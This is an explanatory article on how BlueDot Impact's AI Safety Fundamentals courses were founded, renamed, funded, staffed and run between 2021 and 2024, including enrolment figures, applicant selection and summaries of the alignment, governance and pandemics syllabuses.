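# From AGI Safety Fundamentals to AI Safety Fundamentals: BlueDot Impact's expansion in 2023

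## How the courses became a separate organisation and changed their name

AI Safety Fundamentals was a set of free, part-time online courses on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Organisers in Cambridge, England, started it in 2021 as AGI Safety Fundamentals. The same team founded a nonprofit, BlueDot Impact, in August 2022 to run the courses, and in June 2023 BlueDot changed "AGI" in the name to "AI".

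AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, and these courses dealt mainly with catastrophic harm from advanced ones. AI alignment is the technical problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend. AI governance means the laws, standards, institutions and policies that shape how people build and use AI; BlueDot Impact's *Governance Course* covers foreign policy as well as regulation. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money, and act on what they conclude. Its members had been calling AI safety a pressing problem for some years before the courses began, partly because so few people worked on it. By 2020 they had persuaded many people who had no obvious way to learn more.

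### A reading group that lost its newcomers

The AI safety community in Cambridge had one regular activity at that time, a discussion group whose members read a paper or blog post and met to talk about it. Jamie Bernardi, later a co-founder of BlueDot, ran the group before he took on the course. Many people wanted to join, but attendance stayed low. Newcomers would turn up, fail to follow the conversation and not come back. Nobody had made clear whether they needed to know machine learning, the technique behind modern AI of training software on data. Experienced members had to explain the same basic ideas to each new arrival, and even the regulars had large, random gaps in what they knew.

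The group had nowhere better to send beginners. The usual advice in 2020 was to read everything on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post technical work on alignment, or to talk to a researcher. The forum's posts were not arranged for teaching, and newcomers could not tell the half-baked ideas from the seminal ones. Conversations took up a lot of researchers' time and favoured people confident enough to ask an expert basic questions. Dewi Erwan, an organiser for EA Cambridge, the city's effective altruism group, compared this to a physicist telling people to contribute to quantum physics in a world without physics degrees.

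Some researchers in the field saw no need for a course, because they had taught themselves from the original papers and suspected that anybody serious could do the same. Bernardi partly agreed. He thought a person willing to do that would probably make a good researcher, and that in the early days there were few places for other people to go after a course. But he considered self-teaching wasteful even for the best people, who had other uses for the months it took, and unreliable, since someone searching forums alone might never find the most important ideas. It also produced few researchers, and he expected the field to need many. He also thought a public syllabus would show outsiders what existed, so that they could criticise it or spot what was missing.

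### The pilot and the summer of 2021

In November 2020 Erwan discussed the problem with Richard Ngo, then a PhD student at Cambridge working on the foundations of alignment. Ngo offered to write a structured curriculum. As Bernardi remembers it, the two intended only an onboarding course for the reading group.

The pilot ran from January to March 2021. Ten leaders of local AI safety groups around the world signed up, and Ngo and Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, each led five of them through seven weeks of discussion. The organisers chose group leaders to train people who could run discussions in later rounds. Ngo then revised the curriculum heavily, and applications for a second round opened online in late May. Bernardi recalls the worldwide opening as partly an accident, because Erwan had been preparing a larger course for Cambridge and the pandemic moved it online. Erwan had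 expected about fifty applications but received several times that many, and lockdowns may have contributed to this too.

The summer round began in mid-July with a talk by Ngo that introduced machine learning to participants who had little background in it. For the next seven weeks, participants read for about two hours a week and joined a weekly 90-minute video call with their cohort (a fixed group of about five people) and a facilitator who led the discussion. The organisers had ranked participants by their own estimates of each person's prior knowledge of AI safety, skill in machine learning and career stage, and had put similar people together. This addressed the reading group's problem, because beginners now met other beginners and better-informed participants could start further along. Some applicants had asked for AI governance, so the governance cohorts replaced the last three weeks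 with a short curriculum on that subject.

Facilitators could attend a one-hour workshop, where they practised handling a difficult discussion through role-play. They also had a guide with tips and prompts for each week. The organisers put on two socials and five talks by researchers, and participants could opt in to a weekly one-to-one chat with a randomly chosen partner. Much of the administrative work was finding a substitute cohort for anyone who missed a session.

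After the seven weeks, participants could do an optional project on a subject of their choice, which took about ten hours over four weeks. Many liked having a deadline and a reason to make something of their own, though many also wanted more time, more help or a collaborator. Participants tended not to do the set exercises because facilitators tended not to ask about them. Talks drew only about thirty people each, often because they were held at a bad hour for participants' time zones. A few participants found the readings too "philosophical" and asked for more on contemporary machine learning. Only about half the participants returned the feedback form, so the feedback probably overstates a little how satisfied participants were, but complaints this specific are still useful to an organiser.

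The timeline in BlueDot Impact's *About us* lists only reading groups in 2021 and dates the first AI safety course to 2022. But the summer 2021 round had a curriculum, facilitators, an application process and 168 participants, so 2021 is the better date for the first course.

### Leaving EA Cambridge

The response to the summer round encouraged the organisers to plan similar seminars on alternative proteins (substitutes for meat and other animal products), climate change, nuclear security and biosecurity (protection against dangerous diseases, whether natural or deliberate). By then the AI course needed someone dedicated to it. Jamie Bernardi became that person, as he recounts in *Jamie Bernardi* (Bernardi, 2023), an article for his old Cambridge college's magazine. He had left a job at a sound-recognition company to research safer AI algorithms and meant to go on to a PhD. He had also spent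 four years reaching the forefront of the field on his own, and thought others should have a faster way in. He began running the courses in 2021, planning to continue his research alongside them, but demand grew sharply and the courses displaced it.

Bernardi cites that demand as his reason for founding BlueDot Impact in August 2022, with a seed grant from a philanthropic foundation. His co-founders were Will Saunter, who had been at the same college, and Erwan. The Hear This Idea podcast episode *Dewi Erwan on BlueDot Impact and Scaling High-Impact Organisations* (2022) introduces Erwan as the previous executive director of EA Cambridge.

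Demand meant the courses needed more people. BlueDot Impact's announcement explains in a single sentence why those people left EA Cambridge: the team made a new organisation so that it could focus solely on the courses. EA Cambridge had much else to do, and ran enough programmes to need four paid Zoom accounts in case sessions overlapped. The team had run the AI safety and alternative protein courses. In the months before the announcement, it worked with teaching experts to make the discussions more engaging, set down a formal process for designing courses, built systems for introducing participants to one another, collected opportunities for them to pursue afterwards, and assembled staff who could keep the courses going for years. EA Cambridge could perhaps have done each of these. The case for separation is that such work is slow and has little to show in any one week, so a busy local group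 tends to put it off, while an organisation that does nothing else can more easily protect time for it.

In its call for the February to April 2023 round, BlueDot Impact told applicants that the same team was running the course and that the new project had "spun out of Cambridge Effective Altruism". The course was still called AGI Safety Fundamentals, and Ngo, by then on OpenAI's governance team, still designed its content.

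The name BlueDot did cause some friction. A reader of the announcement asked why the team had chosen it when a biosecurity project already had the same name, evidently the Canadian company that tracks infectious diseases. The team replied that it had been considering names since the summer of 2021 and that the people it surveyed overwhelmingly preferred this one. It had also taken advice inside and outside biosecurity and had talked to the other BlueDot in August and September 2022. It did not expect serious confusion, because it always wrote "BlueDot Impact" in full, its branding looked quite different, and the public mostly encountered the courses through their own websites, such as the one for AGI Safety Fundamentals.

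A second reader then asked whether the other BlueDot had agreed in the talks or had objected and lost. Nobody from the team answered in the thread. A reader who dealt with both organisations said they were "a little annoyed". The team's assurances have also held up poorly since then. The organisation now regularly calls itself just "BlueDot" and teaches a biosecurity course, which brings it closer to the other company's field. BlueDot Impact now has to explain on its website that it is neither the Canadian disease-tracking firm nor a note-taking app also called BlueDot.

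### Dropping "AGI"

The courses' change of name was more visible than the organisational change because most people knew the courses by their websites, not by the organisation. In June 2023, BlueDot Impact renamed the website from "AGI Safety Fundamentals" to "AI Safety Fundamentals". It announced this in a short note in a post inviting applications for a governance course by 25 June (BlueDot Impact, 2023). The team planned to explain why in another post within a week and to answer questions about the rebrand there.

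The new name was in use by 9 June, when *Announcement* (peterhartree, Jamie B and colleagues, 2023) offered audio versions of the core readings under it. On 14 June a reader of the post asked why the name had changed. Bernardi, listed in the byline as "Jamie B", replied the same day that the team would aim to publish something short by the end of the week.

No such post can be found. The promise is first in the list of Bernardi's comments on the forum, with no follow-up. He has since left, and The Human Podcast's *A Safe Future Requires AI Governance & Education* introduces him as BlueDot's former AI Safety Lead. BlueDot's reasons for dropping "AGI" therefore remain unknown.

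An earlier argument about the word "AGI" might seem to explain the name change. When the course was new, some critics feared that it would draw attention to AGI as a powerful technology, and that some of the people it reached might then build AGI before anyone knew how to make it safe. Bernardi thought this worry was reasonable at the time. Few people then believed that anything like AGI was within reach, and he accepts that spreading some ideas can do harm.

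In defence, he pointed out that most applicants expressed a genuine interest in working on safety, not just in learning what AGI could do. He also argued that any extra attention from a course was minor compared with the regular news coverage of AGI after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

Neither part is conclusive. Applicants to a safety course have good reason to profess an interest in safety. The organisers suspected that applicants would overstate their interest in safety careers at the start, so for the summer 2021 round they chose to measure it with a form at the end. The point about ChatGPT is stronger, but it applies only from late 2022. It cannot justify opening the course to the world in 2021, when nobody on the team was counting on such a change. Bernardi admits that he had expected AI safety to remain a niche field well into the 2020s. He concedes that some critics stayed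 unhappy, and says that the team judged wider access to the field to be worth the risk. Whether that judgement was right depends on how many people the course sent into safety work, how many it sent into building more capable systems, and what each group went on to do.

Bernardi does not give any of this as the reason for the new name. It would be an odd reason, because if ChatGPT had already brought AGI to everyone's attention, there was less need to keep the term off a website in June 2023 than two years earlier.

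The old name remained in use for a while. When the podcaster Soroush Pour interviewed Bernardi in September 2023, the notes to the episode, *Getting started in AI safety & alignment w/ Jamie Bernardi*, directed listeners to AI Safety Fundamentals but also recommended "AGI Safety Fundamentals 101", which Pour had taken. On 4 October, a list of curricula from the Centre for Effective Altruism (2023), a charity that supports local effective altruism groups, still used the old name for both the alignment and the governance course.

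BlueDot Impact later dropped "AI Safety Fundamentals" as a separate brand and merged the AI safety and biosecurity sites into its own, probably in 2025, since the old governance site still had a 2025 copyright line. BlueDot said that many students took courses in both subjects, that its technical staff were copying every improvement from one site to another, and that a single name made it clearer that the same people were behind all the courses. "AI Safety Fundamentals" is still the name of the alumni network.

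The word "AGI" returned in a plan for a new set of courses. In it, BlueDot Impact (2025) explained that o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had announced in December 2024, had convinced the team that its existing courses were not comprehensive enough for what was coming. The team interviewed more than fifty experts and settled on four foundational courses, including one called AGI Strategy, for "leaders and entrepreneurs". BlueDot Impact did not explain in the plan why it had brought the word back. As of December 2026, most people, including newcomers, start with *AGI Strategy*, which consists of 25 hours of reading, writing and discussion in small online groups, over five days or five weeks.

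## Finding applicants, places and facilitators

For the summer 2021 round, the organisers received either 258 or 268 applications (their report on the round gives both numbers). They accepted 168 people and found 28 facilitators. For the January 2022 alignment course, they received 450 applications and made 342 offers, according to a May 2024 post by BlueDot Impact. A governance course ran at the same time.

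After that the counts are harder to use, because BlueDot mostly stopped reporting applications and offers. It instead reported how many people it had "trained" or "supported", and seldom explained what a person had to do to be counted. *AGI Safety Fundamentals programme is contracting a low-code engineer* (Jamie B, 2022), an advert that Bernardi posted under his forum name, listed 15, 230 and 520 participants for the first three rounds. The 520 must include the governance course, since the alignment course made only 342 offers. The 230 is probably a mistake, since the summer round had only 196 people, including facilitators, and Bernardi has since remembered 230 as the number who applied.

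BlueDot Impact told potential donors in June 2024 that it had trained 800 people in 2023, while the timeline on its website gives 900. *AI Governance Specialist* (2023), a BlueDot Impact job advert from late that year, gives the highest figure, "over 1,000", which covers everyone the organisation had "supported" to learn about AI safety and pandemics.

| Period | Number | What it counts | Source |
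|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2021 | 258 or 268 | Applications | The organisers |
| Summer 2021 | 168 | People accepted | The organisers |
| January 2022, alignment | 450 | Applications | BlueDot Impact, May 2024 |
| January 2022, alignment | 342 | Offers | BlueDot Impact, May 2024 |
| January 2022, both courses | 520 | Participants | Jamie B, August 2022 |
| 2022 | 400 | Participants | BlueDot Impact, website timeline |
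| August 2022 | 650 | Registrations of interest in the next round | Jamie B, August 2022 |
| 2023 | 800 | People trained in the year | BlueDot Impact, June 2024 |
| 2023 | 900 | People trained in the year | BlueDot Impact, website timeline |
| 2023, most of the year | Over 1,000 | People "supported" | BlueDot Impact, late 2023 |
| 2022 to March 2024 | Over 2,000 | AI safety graduates, cumulative | BlueDot Impact, March 2024 |
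| To June 2024 | 2,000 | People trained, cumulative | BlueDot Impact, June 2024 |
| 2024 | 3,500 | People trained, not marked as annual or cumulative | BlueDot Impact, website timeline |
| Undated | Over 7,000 | People trained, cumulative | BlueDot Impact, organisation profile |
| To 2026 | Over 10,000 | People trained, cumulative | BlueDot Impact, website timeline |

These figures do not add up. The 520 participants of January 2022 and the 900 people of 2023 make 1,420, and some of those 900 took a pandemics course, but the reported number of graduates from the AI safety courses alone was over 2,000 by March 2024. BlueDot may have counted everyone who enrolled, or included rounds missing from this list. The 3,500 for 2024 is probably an annual figure, like the 900 listed above it. In that case BlueDot beat its forecast of 3,000 for the year. If 3,500 is a running total, BlueDot fell well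 short of that forecast.

BlueDot trained 800 people in alignment, governance and pandemics in 2023. That total probably includes the 100 or so people on the pandemics pilot, which puts the AI safety courses at 700 to 800 people. This is 35% to 54% more than the 520 of January 2022, or 75% to 100% more than the 400 in BlueDot's timeline. The 342 offers of January 2022 are a less fair comparison, because they were for one round of one course and include any made to people who never turned up.

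BlueDot's written accounts contain no application numbers for any single round of 2023, so there is no way to check how fast the alignment and governance courses each grew. The only count for governance alone, over 600 graduates by late 2023, includes all its earlier rounds.

### Whether ChatGPT caused the growth

Much of the demand for the courses came before the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, an obvious candidate for the cause of the 2023 expansion. Bernardi founded BlueDot in August 2022 because demand was growing sharply. On 26 August, writing as Jamie B, he reported 650 registrations of interest in the next round before the team had promoted it through its usual channels. Registering takes less effort than applying, but 650 is still a lot of registrations for three months before ChatGPT.

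The team was planning to grow too. Bernardi's "conservative estimate" in the same advert was two programmes, each running two and a half times a year with 200 participants, which comes to 1,000 people a year. The programmes were AI safety and alternative proteins, a different mix from BlueDot's in 2023, but the total is close to BlueDot's 800 to 1,000 people that year. Hear This Idea happened to publish its interview with Erwan, partly about scaling up pilot programmes, on the day ChatGPT came out.

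Applications for the February 2023 alignment round closed on 5 January, five weeks after ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT may well have brought in some of those applicants, but without a count nobody can tell how many. Web traffic provides limited evidence against such an effect. Jones (2024), in *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, reported that BlueDot's traffic from Google had been very stable for a year before the team improved the website in early 2024. Clicks from Google then rose by 174%. Jones, who worked on the alignment course at BlueDot, cautioned that the larger number of courses and growing general interest in AI safety may also have contributed. If ChatGPT had sent a steady stream of newcomers, traffic should have risen during 2023. A single jump in December 2022 would not have shown up, because the stable year began after it. Search was also a minor route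 to the course, accounting for only 8% of applications in March 2024.

The number of people trained also cannot show whether demand grew, because BlueDot did not have room for everyone who applied. More interest would have meant more rejections unless the team also ran more rounds or found more facilitators. In 2023 it ran a course every three to four months and added the pandemics pilot, which is enough to explain an increase in students even if demand stayed the same.

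ChatGPT probably did more to change who was interested. Bernardi says that ChatGPT and faster progress in AI than he had expected brought AI safety to global attention. By autumn 2023, BlueDot was teaching the UK policymakers working on AI regulation.

### Why facilitators limited the places

Facilitators had to know the field well enough to answer a cohort's questions, and few people did. The organisers expected this shortage to limit the January 2022 round. They offered facilitators £800, which they could keep or donate, so that people who could not afford to volunteer could take part. They asked facilitators to commit about four hours a week for eight weeks and to be familiar with at least half the readings, but did not require experience of leading discussions.

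BlueDot Impact still had too few facilitators. It later described sending last-minute messages to people in its network, asking whether they would facilitate or knew somebody who might, and called the shortage "a significant barrier to growth". In its call for the July 2023 governance course, it warned that it would probably have to turn some applicants away for lack of capacity. According to Jones, the supply of facilitators still determined the number of places in March 2024. BlueDot's staff had debated whether to aim to admit every good applicant or to admit only good ones, but the shortage had so far left them little choice.

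Organisers' time was also a constraint in 2022. Jamie B estimated that grouping participants into cohorts took 80 hours a week for the first two or three weeks of a round. BlueDot later automated this work.

BlueDot Impact reported in March 2024 that it had started hiring Teaching Fellows to address the shortage. These facilitators work on short-term contracts and lead five to ten cohorts in a round, while an ordinary facilitator leads one or two. BlueDot chose them by watching each candidate lead a mock discussion, then gave them further training.

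Having Fellows take several cohorts each greatly reduces the number of facilitators BlueDot has to find. BlueDot told donors in 2024 that one round could take 400 students. It put five to eight students in each cohort, so a round of that size would have 50 to 80 cohorts. If each facilitator takes one cohort, BlueDot has to find 50 to 80 people who know the field and are free at the right hours. If Fellows take ten cohorts each, five of them can cover 50 cohorts. Even with 80 cohorts and only five per Fellow, BlueDot needs 16 Fellows.

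It saved little money this way. On the pay scale in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Why facilitate?*, a facilitator earned £1,180 for one cohort, including £240 for training, and £940 for each one after that, up to £9,640 for ten. BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment Teaching Fellow*, an advert from spring 2024, offered £4,900 to £9,600 a round, almost exactly the ordinary pay for five to ten cohorts. On that scale, 50 cohorts would cost £59,000 with 50 facilitators and £48,200 with five Fellows, because 45 fewer people would be paid for training.

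Fellows seem to have been paid less per hour than facilitators in general. The advertised role was 15 to 30 hours a week over 16 weeks, which works out at about £20 an hour, while BlueDot estimated £27 to £40 for facilitators in general. The Fellows' hours did include helping to improve the curriculum and offering participants one-to-one calls. BlueDot believed that facilitators with several cohorts ran better discussions and gave more useful feedback on the curriculum, but it gave no supporting figures. An organiser copying the model should keep a few substitutes ready, because a Fellow who drops out can leave ten cohorts without a leader.

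BlueDot was still planning a programme to expand facilitation when it published its job advert in late 2023, so the Fellows came too late to explain that year's growth.

### Choosing among applicants

The organisers accepted 63% to 65% of applicants in summer 2021, depending on which total is right, and made offers to 76% in January 2022. After the 2021 round, they said they had probably rejected many good people. The course had probably become harder to get into by March 2024. No overall acceptance rate is available for that date, but Jones considered 58% a high rate for applicants from one source.

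By that time BlueDot selected applicants mainly on their answers to three open questions in the application form, and slightly preferred professionals to high-school students. Staff scored the answers and gave each application an overall rating from "strong no" to "strong yes". They usually accepted people with either grade of yes and some of those rated neutral.

Jones then checked how the admitted applicants had done. Facilitators singled out 11% of the "strong yes" participants as especially promising, compared with 5% of the others (p = 0.04). The other two differences were not statistically significant. Among the "strong yes" participants, 14% submitted a high-quality project and 28% missed at most one session, compared with 12% and 30% of the others. Because only one of the three comparisons was significant, and only just, this is weak evidence that the top rating predicted how well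 participants would do.

Based on interviews, Jones suspected that two effects were cancelling out. The top-rated applicants were often keener, but they were also busier, and some skipped the project because they already did similar work in their jobs. Another explanation is that the comparison included only people BlueDot had admitted. The form could have been good for identifying unsuitable applicants but not much help in predicting which suitable ones would do best.

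People rated neutral made up 25% of the course but only 20% of its "strong" participants, which Jones took as a sign that the ratings had some predictive power. This is weak evidence, because he counted everyone rated "strong yes" as a strong participant, along with those who did a high-quality project or whom a facilitator singled out. That definition would lower the neutral share even if the ratings had no predictive power. Jones also looked up a few rejected applicants and concluded that BlueDot should probably have accepted them.

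Career stage predicted who would produce a high-quality project better than the rating did. Of the PhD students, 27% produced one, compared with 6% of postdocs and professors, and Jones decided to give PhD students priority in the next round. He kept professionals ahead of undergraduates because professionals turned up more reliably. Strong participants also wrote clearly, but clear writing was one of the criteria for a high-quality project, so this is partly circular too. Of the strong participants, 94% came from countries with an average GDP per person above $20,000, compared with 81% of other participants. Jones chose not to select on country because he thought that doing so would be unfair and that the real causes might be things like education or a bad internet connection, which BlueDot could look at directly.

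Applicants had trouble with the form as well. Jones (2024) reported in *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* that many had tried to guess what BlueDot wanted and that some could not make their case in the four sentences it suggested per answer. The team explained its criteria better and raised the guideline to seven sentences. It also sent decisions faster. On earlier courses, applicants had waited more than two weeks after the deadline, and one applicant to the July 2023 governance course complained of hearing nothing a month after applying. For the March 2024 course, applications closed on 7 February and 86% of would-be participants had a decision by 9 February.

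### Where applicants came from

In 2021 the organisers advertised on AI safety mailing lists and through effective altruism groups. At the start of 2023, BlueDot Impact did no marketing and relied on word of mouth. By Jones's figures for March 2024, 51% of applicants and 60% of those accepted had still come through a recommendation. The effective altruism community brought in 20% of accepted participants, and another 15% came from 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity with roots in the same movement.

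BlueDot accepted 58% of the applicants from 80,000 Hours and 63% of those from LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. An unusually high 30% of the LessWrong group went on to submit a high-quality project. Jones admitted that staff might have favoured both groups because they already thought about AI safety in BlueDot's terms. Recommendations are therefore a cheap source of good participants but a poor way to reach people new to the subject. Rational Animations, a YouTube channel, reached a wider public. BlueDot accepted only 15% of the applicants from the channel, but 45% of those accepted missed no more than one session, the best rate of any source.

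Paid advertising started badly. BlueDot accepted 14% of the people who applied to the March 2024 course through its LinkedIn adverts, the lowest rate of any source. A third of those accepted dropped out, compared with 17% of participants overall, and none submitted a high-quality project. These percentages are rough because the numbers were small.

The next round went better. Jones (2024), in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, put the advertising cost per accepted applicant at £228 on LinkedIn and £345 on Twitter. Cost per click was a poor guide to which site to use. Reddit charged far less per click than LinkedIn, but each application from Reddit cost £1,575 and BlueDot accepted none of them.

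### Grants and the cost per student

Participants paid nothing, so the courses relied on donors, with much of the money coming through Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker. In June 2022 it recommended $2,009,000 in general support, according to Good Ventures, a foundation that funds many of its recommendations. The grant came shortly before BlueDot's official founding, so it is probably the seed grant that Bernardi mentions. Open Philanthropy followed it with £300,000 in June 2023, and Good Ventures lists another £1,220,321 from July.

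Open Philanthropy's next grant, in August 2024, was originally £3,867,018 (about $4.98 million) over two years. In February 2025 the amount fell to $2,468,511, the figure in Good Ventures' *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2024)*. The funders' grant pages do not explain the change. BlueDot's timeline still lists $5 million raised in 2024, which looks like the original sum. Despite the reduction, BlueDot soon raised much more, reporting $25 million in 2025 and $71 million in all.

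BlueDot put the cost per student at roughly £440 for the January 2022 alignment course and £1,200 for 2023, and expected £550 for 2024. It has not explained what each figure includes. The 2022 figure is for a single round, run by two people on a simple set of web tools. The 2023 figure probably includes much of that year's spending on new courses, websites and software, so teaching a student may not have become much more expensive.

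The expected fall to £550 per student depended on higher enrolment, and the saving would shrink if fewer students came than forecast. The 800 students at £1,200 each cost £960,000, while the 3,000 that BlueDot forecast for 2024 would cost £1.65 million at £550 each. Total spending would therefore rise by about 70% even as the cost per student fell by more than half. Advertising could also reduce the saving, since the £228 that BlueDot paid per accepted applicant through LinkedIn is about two-fifths of £550.

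BlueDot considered charging, both to depend less on grants and to learn whether people valued the courses. When it asked applicants about prices, the lowest price they would trust ranged from $10 to $500, and the highest they would pay ranged from $85 to $2,000. The most one applicant would pay was often less than the lowest price another would trust. People who had already taken a BlueDot course valued it much more highly than applicants did, but they no longer had a reason to pay. Several potentially very strong participants, especially students and civil servants, said a fee would stop them from taking part, so BlueDot kept the courses free.

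## Designing and running the courses of 2023

BlueDot ran three courses in 2023: alignment from February, governance from July and pandemics from October. Each had eight weeks of reading and discussion, then a four-week project phase. Only the pandemics course was entirely new. The alignment syllabus revised Ngo's earlier one, and the governance course dated from 2021, though BlueDot rebuilt most of it.

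### Alignment, February to April

In its call for applicants, BlueDot Impact estimated that participants would work about four hours a week. It most wanted people well placed to do technical alignment research, such as software engineers and students of mathematics, physics or computer science, but it expected a quarter to a half of participants to have other backgrounds.

The early weeks of the alignment course covered why advanced AI might be dangerous, and the later weeks covered researchers' proposed solutions. The archived syllabus, BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment (2023)*, begins with an introduction to machine learning and a unit on AGI. Week two covered reward misspecification, where developers train an AI system with a reward that fails to capture what they want. It also introduced instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek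 power and resources. Week three covered goal misgeneralisation, where a system's skills carry over to new situations but its goal does not carry over as intended.

Weeks four and five covered scalable oversight, ways to supervise AI systems that do a task as well as people or better. One method is to split a hard task into parts that people can check, for instance by summarising short sections of a novel and then summarising the summaries. Another is to have AI systems debate each other or critique each other's answers. Week six covered interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. In week seven, cohorts studied governance unless they chose agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how idealised agents reason and make decisions.

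In *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, Reynolds (2023) estimated that the whole course took about 30 hours. He took it in 2021 and was a paid facilitator in 2022 and 2023. His 2023 cohort chose agent foundations, although he would have preferred governance.

In the 2022 syllabus, Ngo covered reward misspecification and goal misgeneralisation in one week. The 2023 version gave them a week each. To make room, it dropped a week on how misaligned AI might cause a catastrophe and spread that week's readings over the others.

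Ngo's *Alignment 201 curriculum* set out a nine-week sequel for people who wanted to go further. He assumed that readers knew the first course and had taken courses in deep learning and reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding what it does). They spent five weeks on shared topics, then chose agent foundations, the science of deep learning or eliciting latent knowledge (getting a model to report what it knows) for the next two. They finished with a literature review or a project proposal. Ngo meant the curriculum mainly for independent reading until he had run a small pilot. He advised most aspiring researchers to get much more practice in machine learning before reading all of it.

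### Governance, July to September

BlueDot Impact advertised the governance course at around five hours a week. It listed up to two hours of reading, a 90-minute discussion and a one-hour question session with an expert, which add up to at most four and a half hours. It aimed the course at people with policy experience, people with technical backgrounds who wanted to work on governance, and students or others early in their careers. It expected at least a quarter of participants to fit none of these descriptions, and it grouped participants by their policy expertise.

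BlueDot Impact later called this a new course. *AI Governance Course*, the post introducing the original, described an 11-week programme taking two to four hours a week. Its author has since deleted most of the post because the course had changed so much. The reading list in *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)* (Reynolds, 2023) also suggests a thorough rebuild. Of its 40 core entries, 19 date from 2023, including all four on standards and regulation. BlueDot itself wrote or compiled seven of the readings for weeks two to seven.

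The syllabus in BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance (2023)* builds an argument from the risks of AI to ways of regulating it. The first three weeks introduced machine learning, the difficulty of making AI safe, and catastrophic risks including conflict between AI systems and people, AI-assisted bioterrorism, and wars that AI makes worse. Week four covered standards and regulations for the most advanced systems, such as tests for dangerous abilities.

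Domestic regulation does not constrain countries that choose not to regulate, so weeks five and six dealt with them. In week five, participants looked at how a group of cautious countries might stay ahead in AI through export controls on chips, better information security and immigration policies that attract talent. Week six was about persuading more countries to join, with treaties that let each side check the other's compliance without seeing its secrets. Week seven briefly covered other proposals, including slowing AI down and building an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre. Week eight was about careers.

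Participants then chose a track for their projects. Reynolds chose field-building (bringing people and institutions into a new area of research) and began with readings on how others had done this in public health.

### Pandemics, from October

The third course was a pilot for about 100 professionals in medicine, public health and synthetic biology. BlueDot Impact asked them to spend two to three hours preparing and two hours in discussion each week. The readings collected in its podcast *Biosecurity Fundamentals*, which also includes later additions, follow the stages of an outbreak. They start with prevention, such as stopping viruses from crossing from animals to people and screening orders for synthetic DNA. They then cover early-warning systems, how different countries responded to COVID-19, and defences such as vaccines, protective equipment and cleaner indoor air.

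A course like this could spread information that helps someone cause a pandemic. BlueDot consulted people in biosecurity about the risk and took precautions in the syllabus and in the training of facilitators.

### Use of the syllabuses outside BlueDot

BlueDot Impact published its syllabuses, so anyone could teach from them. In March 2024, it estimated that more than 100 local groups around the world were doing so without its active encouragement. It did not explain how it reached this figure, but there are plenty of examples. In *Signup for our Technical AI Safety course*, AISIG, a Dutch AI safety group, named seven other groups that used the alignment course, including ones at Harvard, Oxford, Stanford and MIT. The Centre for Effective Altruism directed groups to a version with no homework, in which participants did all the reading during a two-hour meeting. In *AI Governance*, Nie published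 slides for a 2024 course at Sciences Po, a French university, that followed the 2023 governance syllabus.

BlueDot Impact's *Running versions of our courses* lets groups adapt the materials if they make it clear who is running the course and don't use BlueDot's names in confusing ways. The names have spread even so, and a student group at MIT was still running an eight-week reading group called *AI Safety Fundamentals* in 2026.

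BlueDot gave no details of its training materials for UK policymakers, but they may have resembled its 2023 governance course. BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance for Policy Makers* (2025), which appeared on a training site for Britain's National Health Service, has much the same description as that course.

### From the readings to a project

Participants began each week with the reading. In the 2023 alignment course, BlueDot Impact's unit *Governance (Alignment 23)* opens with what participants should be able to do by the end, such as explain the risks of deploying advanced AI. Its six core readings take 1 hour 40 minutes in all. Each comes with a short note on why it is included and, for one long paper, where to stop. Participants who wanted more had a longer optional list, though few people use such lists. Jones (2024), in *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*,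 found that an optional item rarely had more than 20 readers.

The cohort then met for a discussion. BlueDot Impact's *Template Session Plan* (2024) shows that BlueDot was planning these meetings closely by the March 2024 alignment course. In the second week's meeting, which lasted 1 hour 50 minutes, participants spent the first 15 minutes on questions left over from the reading. They then voted on statements such as "Good AIs will protect us from bad AIs", found out in pairs why they disagreed, and discussed their disagreements as a group. After a break, each person had seven minutes to teach a partner about a case of misaligned AI that they had researched at home. The partners then told the whole cohort what they had learned.

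Peer teaching was among the participants' favourite activities. They told Jones that it gave them a reason to do the exercises, which participants had tended to skip in 2021. Now a partner expected to hear their results.

After the last taught session, participants in March 2024 joined new cohorts and spent four weeks on a project. The project could be research, writing, or practice in a useful skill. Each cohort met weekly to test ideas and report progress, and in the final week they also discussed publishing their work. Participants valued these meetings mostly for holding them to their goals. They valued the feedback less because others in their cohort often worked on different subjects.

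### Running a round by hand and by software

When the February 2023 round began, the courses were on a static web page. Staff could not see who had done the reading, did not record attendance and relied on patchy reports from participants. Whenever someone wanted to change cohorts, a member of staff spent five to ten minutes moving them by hand.

By the end of the year, BlueDot had built the Course Hub, a website where participants could tick off readings, record answers to exercises and find their next meeting. A separate tool gave each cohort a video room and recorded who joined. When a participant changed cohorts on the Hub, it updated BlueDot's records and the participant's Slack channels and calendar.

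Jones counted 1,052 requests to change cohorts in the March 2024 round, of which staff handled 15%, or about 158, by hand. At the old rate of five to ten minutes each, handling all 1,052 would have taken 88 to 175 hours, compared with 13 to 26 hours for the 158. The time saved was probably less than the difference between these figures, because staff were left with the harder requests, where no good cohort was available, and because people may ask to move more often when it takes only a few clicks.

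The new software also created extra work for staff. At one point automatic switching broke, and staff had to handle many requests themselves. The Hub often lost participants' answers to exercises, and 16% of responses to the end-of-course survey included complaints about technical problems with it. Some people stopped using it for their answers, so Jones could no longer see their progress on the exercises. Another new program removed anyone who missed two sessions in a row. Because of a bug, some participants received emails wrongly telling them they had been removed, and staff had to sort out the confusion.

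Software could not do the most time-consuming jobs. Preparing the curriculum took the most staff time in March 2024, partly because Jones found few good introductions to several core topics and had to write some himself. He expected the next round to need 70% to 80% less of this work, since most sessions would stay the same. Staff also spent several days reading over a thousand applications and answered about 550 emails and Slack messages.

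BlueDot reported that it could now launch a course every month, rather than every four or five months, with the same number of staff, and it planned to do so throughout 2024. Its reviews mention alignment courses that began in March, June and October and a governance course that began in April. These four fall short of one a month, though BlueDot may have run others. The gap between launches did shorten. In 2024 the governance course began about a month after the alignment course, compared with five months in 2023.

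### Attendance and projects

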